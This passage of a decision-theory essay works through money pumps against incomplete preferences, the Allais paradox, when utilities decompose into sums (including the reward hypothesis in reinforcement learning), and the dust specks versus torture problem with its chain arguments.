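At offer 4 she might do either, because she has no preference between the two results. Refusing offer 3 could therefore lead to paying $5 for a phone call she could have had free, and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to the free call. So Nora, if she is cautious, takes the call at offer 3. Offer 2 is then a choice between the play at a cost of $10 and the free call, and again she might do either. Refusing offer 1 is therefore risky, because she might end up $10 poorer rather than $5, and she couldn't get anything she prefers to the play at a cost of $5. So she pays $5 for a ticket she already had.

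Nora can escape by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. At offer 4 she has turned down a free phone call, so she won't pay $5 for one. At offer 2 she has turned down the play at $5, so she won't pay $10. Refusing offer 1 can then lead only to the free play or the free call, so she has no reason to pay. This rule also blocks the earlier pump, because once she has given up the free ticket she won't buy it back for $5. She also needs some foresight to avoid reaching a point where every remaining option is worse than one she turned down.

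Gustafsson would object that the rule violates Decision-Tree Separability. On this principle, once the free ticket is gone, Nora should consider only what she can still get, not the fact that she passed it up. He also considers an agent who is certain that she will break ties safely, and replies that his case for caution doesn't depend on any assumption about what she expects to do.

This is less convincing here than it was for transitivity. The resolute candidate has to turn down a contract he prefers, whereas Nora never acts against a preference, because her rule only settles choices that her preferences leave open. She also seems to have no reason to guard against paying $10 if she knows she won't pay it.

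Writers on AI safety disagree about the same question. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a traveller who wastes money on taxi rides between cities because her preferences are circular, and presents this as an instance of "a large family of coherence theorems". Writers in the field have often taken such theorems to show that an agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies, meaning strategies worse than another available one. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) replies that no theorem shows this. A commenter on the post calls its title "straightforwardly wrong", since the theorems that people cite exist, and says that Thornley needed a better case against completeness.

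Thornley is right on the main point. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem both assume completeness, so neither can show that an agent with incomplete preferences will lose anything. Gustafsson argues that such an agent will lose something, but relies on philosophical premises such as Decision-Tree Separability, which one can reject without making a mathematical error.

### A set of utility functions

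Without completeness, expected utility can still represent an agent's preferences, but it takes a set of utility functions rather than just one. The agent prefers one lottery to another when every function in the set gives it a higher expected utility, and she has a gap in her preferences when the functions disagree. Two functions are enough to represent Nora's preferences about her evening.

| | First function | Second function |
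|---|---|---|
| play with a free drink | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| play | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| phone call | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| wet walk | 0 | 0 |

Both functions rank the drink above no drink, but they differ on the phone call, with or without the drink. They still give the same preference for many gambles. For example, a gamble with an 80% chance of the play with the drink and a 20% chance of a wet walk has an expected utility of 0.576 on the first function and 0.416 on the second. Both are below 0.60, so Nora prefers the call.

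Preferences of this kind satisfy transitivity and independence, since each function does so separately. The converse also holds if we assume a somewhat stronger continuity condition. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok published a general version in 2004, but the idea is easier to see with finitely many outcomes. Moving from one lottery to another changes the probabilities of the outcomes. By independence, whether Nora finds such a change acceptable depends only on its proportions, not on its size or on where she starts. By transitivity, two acceptable changes add up to an acceptable one. The acceptable changes therefore form a convex cone, a region that contains all sums and positive multiples of its members. The stronger continuity condition ensures that the cone includes its own boundary, so flat surfaces through the origin can mark it off exactly. Each surface corresponds to a utility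 function, and the changes on its acceptable side are those that don't lower that function's expected value.

If Nora's preferences are complete, then for every change, she accepts either the change or its reverse. The cone is then everything on one side of a single surface (unless she is indifferent between all lotteries), and one function is enough. Without completeness, she also needs a rule for choosing when the functions disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theorists rule out an option only if another available option does at least as well on every function and better on at least one. Under more cautious rules, she chooses the option whose lowest expected utility across the functions is highest.

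### Independence

The Allais choices appeared earlier with Nora's evenings as prizes. The usual version has large sums of money as prizes and a hundred tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. Could a very cautious utility function explain this? Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of the three prizes, in millions. If L1 has a higher expected utility than L2, then

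u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1),

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5).

If L4 has a higher expected utility than L3, then

0.90u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) leaves

0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1).

The two results contradict each other whatever the utilities are, so no attitude to money can explain both choices. Counting the regret of losing a sure million as part of the outcome can restore consistency, but then one has to decide what counts as the same outcome.

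Buchak thinks the choices can be rational as they stand. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013) she argues that agents may care about how a lottery's possible outcomes are spread out, and not only about their average. Her theory adds a risk function r to utilities and probabilities, which represents how willing an agent is to risk something bad for a chance of something good. The value of a lottery is the utility of its worst outcome plus the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, with each gain weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p².

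With utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5 for the three prizes, the cautious agent's values are:

- L1: 1
- L2: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.5 = 0.9851
- L3: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- L4: 0.10² × 1.5 = 0.015

She prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, as many people do. Someone with the same utilities who maximized expected utility would choose L2 and L4. The difference comes from the risk function, which lowers the weight by 0.0199 when the chance of a prize falls from 100% to 99%, but by only 0.0021 when it falls from 11% to 10%.

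One drawback of the theory is that an agent can dislike randomizing between two options she finds equally good. Suppose the same agent can choose between a sure prize with utility 0.25 and a 50% chance of a prize with utility 1, otherwise getting nothing. She is indifferent, since 0.5² × 1 = 0.25. But if a coin toss decides which of the two she gets, the combined lottery is worth only 0.75² × 0.25 + 0.25² × 0.75 = 0.1875, so she would pay to avoid the toss.

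In 2024, Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Williamson defended an alternative that avoids this, called *weighted linear utility*. It gives each outcome a weight as well as a utility. A lottery's value is the average utility of its outcomes, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability times its weight. If $0 has a weight of 6 and the other prizes a weight of 1, then L2 is worth 1.04/1.05, or about 0.990, which is less than the sure million. L3 is worth about 0.020 and L4 about 0.027, so the Allais pattern appears again. But randomizing between two lotteries of equal value now gives a lottery with the same value, because the new value is a weighted average of two equal numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory also allows an agent's attitude to risk to vary with how much utility is at stake.

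Both theories still face a money pump. Suppose the organizer first announces whether the winning ticket is among tickets 1–11 or tickets 12–100. If it is among 12–100, the player gets $1 million. If it is among 1–11, she chooses between $1 million and a gamble that pays $5 million unless the winning ticket is ticket 1. Buchak's cautious agent can predict that she would take the gamble, because it has a 10/11 chance of winning and she values it at (10/11)² × 1.5, or about 1.24. Her plan therefore amounts to L2. But she prefers L1, so she would pay, say, $1,000 in advance to have the gamble removed, even though she could get the full $1 million by turning it down for free.

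Anyone with the Allais preferences faces a similar problem. Once she learns that the ticket drawn is one of 1–11, her choice is the same whether tickets 12–100 pay a million or nothing. If she would then take the gamble, she abandons the plan she preferred in the first pair. If she would take the million, as the weighted-linear agent above would because she values the gamble at about 0.94, she abandons the plan she preferred in the second. If she would be indifferent, she can't count on carrying out either plan. Gustafsson argues more generally that money pumps show the Allais preferences to be irrational.

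Edward McClennen and Mark Machina reply that the player should carry out her original plan. This is resolute choice, and it has the same drawback as before. On hearing that the ticket is among the first eleven, she has to turn down a gamble she now prefers. Nora's rule for gaps doesn't help, because there is no gap. Being able to choose after the announcement hurts the player, so she would pay to choose without hearing it. An agent who maximizes expected utility never has a reason to pay to avoid free evidence. Buchak instead defends paying to avoid it by separating epistemic rationality, which concerns what to believe, from instrumental rationality, which concerns how to get what one wants. Someone who accepts this defense has little reason to give up the Allais preferences, but those who think a rational person should never pay to know less have a strong argument for independence.

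### Do people endorse the axioms?

Savage reversed one of his own preferences and wrote that he had "corrected an error". If most people who break an axiom react the same way once they see the conflict, that is some evidence that the axiom expresses a standard they already hold. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested for this reaction in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

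Participants first saw a series of rules, drawn with coloured circles standing for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves, and the decision could affect their pay. Six of the rules were axioms, including transitivity and independence. Another six were their opposites, such as "if A is preferred to B and B to C, then C is preferred to A", and six more were meaningless. Participants then answered 33 questions about lotteries, chosen to provoke violations. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

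About 85% selected the axioms, and roughly 10% selected their opposites. For independence, the figures were 83% and 14%. But 75% of those who selected independence went on to violate it. When they saw the conflicts, they responded as follows (the remaining cases involved other changes).

| Rule | Changed lottery choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 47% | 13% | 37% |
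| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposite of independence | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence (online) | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence (online) | 31% | 22% | 41% |

The last two rows come from an online follow-up with 500 people, of whom 75% selected independence and 25% selected its opposite. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret a changed lottery choice as a sign that the original was a mistake, which is plausible for transitivity. The evidence is much weaker for independence. In the online study, people who had selected the opposite of independence changed their choices to fit it just as often, and hardly anyone would conclude that their original choices had violated a genuine standard of rationality. Participants who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to change their choices to fit independence than to drop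 it, whereas those who scored above average did each about equally often.

Completeness was not among the six axioms. Participants had to pick a lottery in every question, so someone who could not compare the two lotteries would have looked the same as someone who preferred one of them.

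## Why does the theorem assign utility only to whole possible worlds?

An outcome covers everything the agent cares about, so philosophers also call it a whole possible world. The theorem assigns a utility to each world, but not to the things that happen within it, such as the weather or what Nora has for lunch. People often score the good and bad features of an outcome separately and add up the scores. This may suit some agents, but it doesn't follow from the four axioms. The outcomes in a lottery exclude each other, whereas the parts of an outcome occur together and can change one another's value.

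### Alternatives and parts

Suppose Nora prefers a glass of red wine to a glass of white. By the independence axiom, she must also prefer a coin toss between red wine and a plate of fish to a coin toss between white wine and the same plate of fish. She can't object that red wine goes badly with fish, since neither coin toss could give her both. But she may well prefer fish with white wine to fish with red, and none of the axioms forbids this.

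Economists call two goods complements if having one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. The branches of a lottery are mutually exclusive, so, as von Neumann and Morgenstern put it, "no possibility of complementarity and the like exists" between them. Fishburn and Wakker point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern used this argument to justify the condition that a mixture of a better and a worse thing lies between the two. The economist Paul Samuelson hesitated to accept independence before 1950, but wrote that "much brooding over the magic words" *mutually exclusive* changed his mind.

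The argument removes only one reason for violating the axiom. Buchak's cautious agent knows she will get just one of the prizes, but she still cares about how the possible prizes are spread out. The fact that the prizes exclude each other doesn't show that she is wrong to care.

The word "independence" has caused confusion because economists already used it for a different condition. In the late nineteenth century they usually valued a basket of goods by adding up a separate utility for each good, and "independence" came to mean that such a sum exists. Samuelson then proposed the name "strong independence" for the axiom about lotteries. According to Fishburn and Wakker, he probably chose it by analogy with the condition for adding up goods.

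The two ideas also share their mathematics. In the Allais tables, each column stands for a group of tickets, and independence requires Nora to ignore any column in which two lotteries agree. If the columns are the courses of a meal, the same rule requires her to ignore any course that two menus have in common. Fishburn and Wakker call the rule for menus *conjoint independence* and show that it has the same form as Savage's version of the independence axiom. But the reason for ignoring shared tickets is that only one ticket will be drawn. Nora will eat every course, so that reason does not justify ignoring the fish on both menus when she picks the wine.

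Expected utility is a sum, which makes the confusion even easier. But that sum is over possible prizes, of which Nora will get exactly one, and we can't use it to work out the utility of a prize from its parts.

### Sun and a sandwich

Suppose Nora's day can vary only in whether it is sunny and whether she has a sandwich. Her utilities are as follows.

| | No sandwich | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|
| No sun | 0 | 0.4 |
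| Sun | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Suppose a woman likes sunshine and sandwiches, but was taught as a child that eating bread in the sun is bad, so she prefers a day with either one alone to a day with both. She ranks lotteries over the four possible days (both, only sunshine, only a sandwich, or neither) by expected utility, so she satisfies all four axioms.

These numbers can't be written as the sum of a sun term and a sandwich term. If they could, the day with both and the day with neither would have the same total utility as the day with only sun and the day with only a sandwich, because each pair would contain the same terms. But the totals are 0.3 and 0.8. Rescaling u to au + b doesn't help, because the totals become 0.3a + 2b and 0.8a + 2b, which still differ.

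Her gambles show the same thing. Consider two coin tosses:

- heads gives sun and a sandwich, tails gives neither;
- heads gives sun only, tails gives a sandwich only.

Each lottery gives her a 50% chance of sun and a 50% chance of a sandwich. The first has an expected utility of 0.15 and the second 0.4, so she prefers the second. Someone who knew only her chances of getting each thing couldn't tell which lottery she would choose, because her choice depends on whether she gets the sun and the sandwich together.

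This is why the outcomes have to be whole worlds. Suppose we treated "Nora has a sandwich" as an outcome and left out the weather. The sandwich adds 0.4 to her utility on a grey day and subtracts 0.1 on a sunny one. If the chance of sun is p whatever she eats, the sandwich changes her expected utility by 0.4 − 0.5p, which is positive when p is below 80% and negative when it is above, so the sandwich has no utility of its own. In practice nobody describes a whole world, and a short description does no harm if everything it leaves out is the same under every option or doesn't affect the value of what it includes.

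The forum essay *Pinpointing Utility* makes this point by calling utilities "monolithic". Its narrator finds a tasty sandwich exactly as good as a 30% chance of sun in place of the usual rain, and exactly as good as a 1/500 chance of spending tomorrow as a whale. A sunny day is therefore as good as a 1/150 chance of being a whale, because all of these are lotteries over whole days. But a day with two sandwiches need not be as good as a 1/250 chance of being a whale, because the second sandwich may be worth much less than the first. The narrator also can't take the benefit of being a whale from one outcome and add it to another, because the other outcome may have no oceans.

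The theorem guarantees only a "monolithic" utility function, which assigns utility to whole possible worlds. Some agents' utilities are also sums of the utilities of a world's parts, as the essay allows, but this is an additional fact about their preferences that the theorem does not imply.

### What it takes to get a sum

Adding up scores is still common. Employers give candidates points for experience and references, and reviewers score cars' features in the same way. According to *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, which Peter Fishburn published in 1965, most such procedures assume, often implicitly, that the parts are independent. The textbook chapter *Separability* gives the example of a student who scores every course on offer and signs up for the top four. This could work badly if all four cover the same material.

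Fishburn's article gives a condition, now usually called *additive independence*, under which a VNM utility is a sum. For two parts it uses the pair of coin tosses above. Pick a reference level for each part, such as no sun and no sandwich, and call these x₀ and y₀. The condition is that for any other levels x and y, the agent is indifferent between

- a coin toss between (x, y) and (x₀, y₀), and
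- a coin toss between (x, y₀) and (x₀, y).

Since expected utility represents her preferences, this indifference means that

½u(x, y) + ½u(x₀, y₀) = ½u(x, y₀) + ½u(x₀, y),

and rearranging gives

u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + [u(x₀, y) − u(x₀, y₀)].

The first term on the right depends only on x and the bracketed term only on y, so the utility is a sum. Conversely, if the utility is a sum, both coin tosses contain the same terms, so she must be indifferent between them. The argument doesn't require u to be continuous or the parts to be measurable in any unit. The essay about the whale uses the same pair of gambles to explain what it would mean for sun and sandwiches to be independent.

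Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, applies the test to a bridge whose cost and completion time are both uncertain. One gamble gives an even chance of a bridge that costs $100 million and takes four years or one that costs $150 million and takes six years. The other gives an even chance of $100 million and six years or $150 million and four years. An official would prefer the second gamble if she could keep her job after a late bridge or an expensive one, but not after a bridge that was both. Adding a score for cost to a score for time would misrepresent her preferences.

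With three or more parts, the general condition is that two lotteries are equally good whenever they give the same probabilities for each part taken separately. Coin tosses are still enough to test this if every combination of parts is possible, but not otherwise. Suppose a café sells only six lunches:

| | White bread | Rye bread | Corn bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato soup | yes | no | yes |
| Leek soup | yes | yes | no |
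| Onion soup | no | yes | yes |

A coin-toss test needs two soups that both come with the same two breads. No two soups here do, so no coin toss can reveal a problem. But if utility is a sum, tomato with white, leek with rye and onion with corn must have the same total utility as tomato with corn, leek with white and onion with rye, because each trio contains every soup and every bread once. A customer who cares about good pairings could easily prefer an equal chance of each lunch in the first trio to an equal chance of each in the second. Her preferences would then pass every available coin-toss test even though her utility was not a sum.

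When a sum does exist, the preferences determine it about as precisely as they determine the utility function. Fishburn proves that each term can have its own zero point but all the terms must share one unit. Doubling Nora's sandwich scores without doubling her sun scores would change how much sun she would give up for a sandwich.

### Why sure outcomes are not enough

The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that a much weaker condition, which concerns only sure outcomes and not lotteries, leads to a different kind of sum. The chapter *Separability* explains this condition, called *strong separability*, with flats that differ in size, location and rent. Suppose someone prefers a central flat of 50 m² to a 40 m² flat at the beach when both cost £500, but reverses this preference when both cost £400. This violates strong separability, which requires that when two flats share some features,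 her preference between them does not depend on what those features are. Strong separability is the same condition as conjoint independence, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, who wrote a 1976 textbook on decisions with several objectives, called it preferential independence.

If at least three features matter to her, and her preferences are complete, transitive and strongly separable, then some sum of separate scores ranks the flats as she does. (Debreu also needed a continuity assumption for infinite sets of options, and a different condition when there are only two features.)

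But that sum need not be a VNM utility, because it only has to rank the sure outcomes correctly. Suppose Nora no longer dislikes bread in the sun, and a third good thing becomes possible, a visit from a friend. Her utility depends only on how many of the three she gets.

| Good things | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.925 |

Giving each good thing one point ranks the sure outcomes correctly, and her preferences satisfy Debreu's condition. But she prefers one good thing for certain, which has a utility of 0.4, to a coin toss that gives her either two good things or none, which has an expected utility of 0.35. If she maximized the expected number of points, she would be indifferent between them. Her preferences fail Fishburn's condition, and no sum of three separate terms gives her utilities.

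Her utilities still have a simple structure. Each good thing reduces the distance between her utility and 1.6 by a quarter, from 1.6 to 1.2, then to 0.9, then to 0.675. Her utility is therefore 1.6 minus a product, in which 1.6 is multiplied by 0.75 once for each good thing. Decision analysts in the tradition of Keeney and Raiffa call this the *multiplicative form*, and it follows from a condition between Debreu's and Fishburn's in strength. The condition requires that, for each part of the outcome, the agent's preferences between lotteries over that part stay the same whatever level the other part is fixed at.

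For two parts the derivation is short. Choose the scale so that u(x₀, y₀) = 0, and write f(x) for u(x, y₀) and g(y) for u(x₀, y). If lotteries over x have the same order at every level of y, then by the uniqueness of VNM utility, the utilities of x at one level of y are a positive affine transformation of those at any other. So for some positive number a(y),

u(x, y) = a(y)f(x) + g(y).

Reversing the roles of the two parts gives, for some positive c(x),

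u(x, y) = c(x)g(y) + f(x).

Setting these equal and rearranging gives

[a(y) − 1] / g(y) = [c(x) − 1] / f(x)

wherever f and g are not zero. The left side depends only on y and the right side only on x, so both must equal some constant k. Hence

u(x, y) = f(x) + g(y) + k f(x)g(y).

If k = 0, this is Fishburn's sum. Otherwise one can rewrite it as a product, 1 + ku(x, y) = [1 + kf(x)][1 + kg(y)]. Two good things together are worth more than the sum of their separate values when k is positive, and less when k is negative. In the example with three good things, k is −0.625, so two of them together are worth 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.625 × 0.16 = 0.7.

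The earlier Nora, who disliked bread in the sun, fails even this condition. She prefers sun when she has no sandwich but prefers no sun when she has one, so no positive a(y) can relate the two cases. Yet all three versions of Nora's preferences (additive, multiplicative and neither) satisfy the four axioms.

One argument for separability is that it helps identify what an agent ultimately cares about. If Nora wanted happiness for its own sake, more of it should be an improvement whatever else is the case. So, as *Separability* suggests, a failure of separability may mean that we have chosen the wrong list of features. Perhaps Nora never cared about sun and sandwiches, only about enjoying herself. This is a fair diagnosis of her case, but it doesn't follow that utility is a sum over parts picked in advance, such as days or people. A person may also care about a pattern for its own sake. The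 same chapter gives the example of someone who wants four friends to be equally happy, and would rather have all four at level 2 than three at level 2 and one at level 8.

### Sums over time

When people add up the utilities of a world's parts, those parts are most often stretches of time. Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoided this issue by placing all events at one standard moment, preferably in the near future. They called the issue's connections with the theory of saving and interest "as yet extremely obscure".

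Suppose someone cares only about how pleasant each day is. If her preferences over sequences of days are strongly separable, Debreu's theorem gives a sum with one term per day. The terms may be quite different functions unless her preferences are also *stationary*, which means that putting the same extra day in front of two sequences never changes their order. The economist Tjalling Koopmans's article *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960) is an early study of such preferences. With both conditions, the value of a sequence A₁, A₂, A₃, … is

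V(A₁) + δV(A₂) + δ²V(A₃) + …

where δ is a fixed number. If δ is ½, a pleasure tomorrow counts half as much as the same pleasure today, and a quarter as much if it comes the day after.

The usual argument for stationarity is that it prevents one's later preferences from conflicting with one's earlier ones. Suppose someone prefers £100 today to £105 tomorrow, but £105 in eleven days to £100 in ten. If her attitudes don't change, then in ten days she will want the £100, against her earlier wishes.

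Someone might like an occasional glass of wine, but not two evenings in a row. She prefers wine tonight to no wine, but her preference reverses if an evening of wine is added before both options. *Separability* points out that she violates both stationarity and separability. But she never disagrees with her future self, because on every evening she thinks she should have wine only if she had none the day before, so the argument from future disagreement gives her no reason to change her preferences.

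For lotteries over sequences, rather than sure sequences, Fishburn derives a discounted sum from three further conditions. He assumes that only the probabilities for each day taken separately matter, that the agent ranks lotteries over a single day's results the same way whichever day it is, and that a form of stationarity holds. He calls these conditions "doubtful in most situations", and in an exercise he asks whether the reader can imagine a situation in which any of them seems reasonable. He also gives a weaker condition that suits the wine drinker better. If only the probabilities for each pair of consecutive days matter, utility is a sum with one term for each pair, and a term can be low when both days include wine.

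The same question arises in reinforcement learning, where a computer program receives a number, called a reward, after each step and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that we can understand all goals as maximizing the expected sum of such rewards. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out what this requires of preferences. They take the outcomes to be whole histories, meaning everything the program observes and does. The four axioms then give each history a utility. One could define the reward for a step as how much the step changes the utility of the history so far, but computing that reward might require remembering the entire past.

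For a reward that depends only on the latest step, they add a fifth axiom. Write tA for the history that begins with step t and continues with A. In its simplest form, the axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between a coin toss between tA and B and a coin toss between tB and A. She has the same chance of going through t either way, and she must not care which history it delays. The general version allows discounting:

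u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from step to step. Now let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of step t alone. Then

u(tA) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A),

and applying this repeatedly turns the utility of a history into a discounted sum of rewards, one per step. Bowling and colleagues prove that such a sum exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms.

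The wine drinker satisfies the first four axioms and violates the fifth. Wine is better than no wine on its own but worse than no wine after an evening of wine, so γ would have to be negative. The remedy is to describe each step in more detail, so that "wine after an evening without" and "wine after an evening with" count as different steps and can have different rewards. Bowling and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for an agent that dislikes variation in its total reward.

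An earlier paper, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), had proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward based only on the current situation. In one of its examples, a program faces two situations and has two actions to choose from. Its task is to take a different action in each situation, and either pairing is acceptable. Whether an action is right therefore depends on what the program does in the other situation. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to express this task to their fifth axiom. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that researchers should be aware of the restrictions they accept when they write a goal as a reward, and be open to other ways of describing goals.

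## Can a rational agent prefer any number of dust specks to one torture?

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky posed the *dust specks problem*, asking his readers to choose between two events. In the first, one person is tortured for fifty years. In the second, each of 3^^^3 people gets a speck of dust in the eye, which irritates it just long enough for them to notice and blink. Neither event has further consequences, so no driver crashes because of a speck. According to Yudkowsky, most people chose the specks, and in a second essay in 2008 he argued that they were wrong.

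The number 3^^^3 is written in a notation named after the computer scientist Donald Knuth. One arrow stands for ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows build a tower of exponents, so 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows use that result as the height of a new tower, so 3^^^3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 3s. The top three layers equal about 7.6 trillion, and adding a fourth gives a number with about 3.6 trillion digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Yudkowsky wanted a number so large that nobody would need to work out how many specks equal one torture.

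The theorem does not show that enough dust specks must be worse than one torture. Utilities are real numbers, so enough small losses would add up to more than any large one, but the four axioms don't imply that losses within a single world add up.

### Two agents who disagree

Suppose that n people all suffer a harm of intensity h and that everything else about the world stays fixed. Torture has an intensity of 1 and a speck has an intensity of 10⁻¹², a trillionth of that. Nora's utility for such a world is

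u(h, n) = −h·n/(n + 1000).

The fraction n/(n + 1000) approaches 1 as n grows but never reaches it, so Nora's utility from a harm of intensity h stays above −h however many people suffer it. Her friend Omar multiplies the intensity by the number of people, so his utility is −h·n.

| | Nora | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| nobody suffers | 0 | 0 |
| one speck | about −10⁻¹⁵ | −10⁻¹² |
| a trillion specks | just above −10⁻¹² | −1 |
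| 3^^^3 specks | just above −10⁻¹² | −10⁻¹² × 3^^^3 |
| one torture | about −0.001 | −1 |

Suppose Nora prefers any number of dust specks to one torture, Omar prefers the torture once there are more than a trillion specks, and both rank lotteries by the expected value of a real-valued function. Any agent who ranks lotteries this way satisfies all four axioms, so the axioms allow either preference.

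Nora treats torture as finitely bad, and she will accept a small enough chance of it to prevent specks. For her, a single speck is exactly as bad as a 10⁻¹² chance of one torture. More specks are worse, but no number of them is worse than about a 10⁻⁹ chance of one torture. She would therefore rather let 3^^^3 people get specks than accept a one-in-a-million chance that one person is tortured.

Her formula covers only worlds in which everyone who suffers does so equally, but it is easy to extend. For each intensity t between 0 and 1, let N(t) be the number of people who suffer a harm of at least t. Nora's utility is then the average of −N(t)/(N(t) + 1000) over all values of t. If n people all suffer a harm of intensity h, N(t) is n up to h and zero above it, so the average equals the original formula. Nora is impartial, because her utility doesn't depend on who suffers, and any increase in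 anyone's suffering lowers it, even one extra speck.

### What choosing torture requires

In an online discussion, the writer of *Pinpointing Utility* said that one can satisfy the axioms and choose the specks, and listed what the usual argument for torture needs:

- utility is a sum of one term for the amount of torture and another for the number of specks;
- both terms keep going in one direction and have no limit;
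- more torture and more specks are both bad, and worlds with enough specks are possible.

These conditions are sufficient, because if the specks term falls without limit, it eventually falls by more than the utility lost to one torture. But the first two conditions are stronger than necessary.

An agent can prefer one torture to a large enough number of dust specks even if her utility is not a sum of a torture term and a specks term. Suppose she thinks specks are twice as bad when one person is being tortured, and her utility for T tortures and n specks is −T − s − Ts, where s is n trillionths. The last term depends on both numbers, so her utility is not such a sum. She still chooses one torture without specks over more than a trillion specks without torture, because the torture has a utility of −1 and the specks have a lower one.

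The specks term also doesn't have to fall without limit for enough specks to be worse than one torture. If we replace the 1,000 in Nora's formula with ten trillion, her utility still stays above −h however many harms of intensity h occur. But one torture now has a utility of about −10⁻¹³, and about 1.1 trillion specks are enough to bring her utility below that.

The choice is between two worlds, one with a torture and no specks, the other with n specks and no torture. An agent chooses torture for large enough n if and only if the utility of the second world eventually drops below that of the first as n grows. The utilities of worlds that contain both don't affect this choice.

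This follows if each speck lowers utility by the same amount c, because n specks then lower it by nc, which exceeds any finite loss once n is large enough. An agent with this constant loss must be indifferent between one speck for certain and a coin toss between two specks and none, and likewise between a million specks for certain and a coin toss between two million and none. The axioms also allow Nora's preferences. She barely prefers the coin toss in the first case and strongly prefers it in the second, because to her two million specks are hardly worse than one million.

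The total loss can grow without limit even if each additional speck counts for less than the one before, provided the losses don't shrink too fast. If the second speck counts half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the total passes a trillion times the first loss when the number of people has about 434 billion digits. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of 3s, and a tower of only four 3s already exceeds that number. If each speck instead counts half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds twice the first loss.

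A comment in the discussion *[SEQ RERUN] Torture vs. Dust Specks* tries to reach the same conclusion from impartiality. Slightly tidied, the argument starts with a trillion people who suffer 0, 1, 2, …, 999,999,999,999 units of pain, where a trillion units amount to torture. Adding one unit to each person gives the levels 1, 2, 3, …, 1,000,000,000,000. Torturing the person who had no pain instead gives the same levels in a different order. Anyone who doesn't care which person has which level must find the two results equally bad.

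Nora agrees that they are equally bad, and she still prefers specks to torture in Yudkowsky's problem. In the comment's example, one extra unit of pain pushes the worst-off person over the line into torture, while in Yudkowsky's problem nobody starts out near that line. The result carries over only if we assume, as the constant loss does, that an extra unit of pain is equally bad no matter how much that person and everyone else already suffer.

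### The chain argument

Several philosophers have argued for choosing the torture without assuming that losses add up. They compare torture with something slightly milder that happens to many more people, and repeat the comparison until they reach something trivial.

In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) suggests that one death is better than some large number of mutilations, that this number of mutilations is better than a larger number of some lesser misfortune, and so on through broken ankles and mild ankle sprains down to mild headaches. If every step is right and "better than" is transitive, then one death is better than some number of mild headaches. To make the steps plausible, Norcross argues that someone who denied all of them would have to think a single sprained ankle is worse than billions of headaches.

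Other versions concern a single life and trade the intensity of pain against its duration. Rachels (1998) begins with a year of excruciating agony, moves to a hundred years of slightly milder pain, then ten thousand years of pain slightly milder still, and ends with 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain. Larry Temkin begins with two years of torture and doubles the duration at each step until he reaches a hangnail that hurts for thousands of years or longer. Carlson's *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* traces examples with roughly this structure back to the economist Roy Harrod in 1936.

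Yudkowsky applies the idea to his own problem in his second essay. He thinks it is better for one person to be tortured for fifty years than for a googol people (10¹⁰⁰) to be tortured for fifty years minus one second. He then makes the harm slightly milder again and multiplies the number of people by another googol. By then he had changed the number of dust specks from 3^^^3 to a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol), which is large enough for 10⁹⁸ such steps.

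The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) gives a recent version of the argument in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*. Boiling one person in 200-degree water is torture. Putting a hundred people in water at 199.99 degrees is surely worse, and putting ten thousand in water at 199.98 degrees is worse still. After enough of these steps, the water is only mildly uncomfortable.

All these arguments have the same three premises. Stated for numbers of people, they are:

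1. For any harm and any number of sufferers, a slightly milder harm to some larger number of people is worse.
2. A finite series of such slight steps leads from torture to a speck.
3. "Worse than" is transitive.

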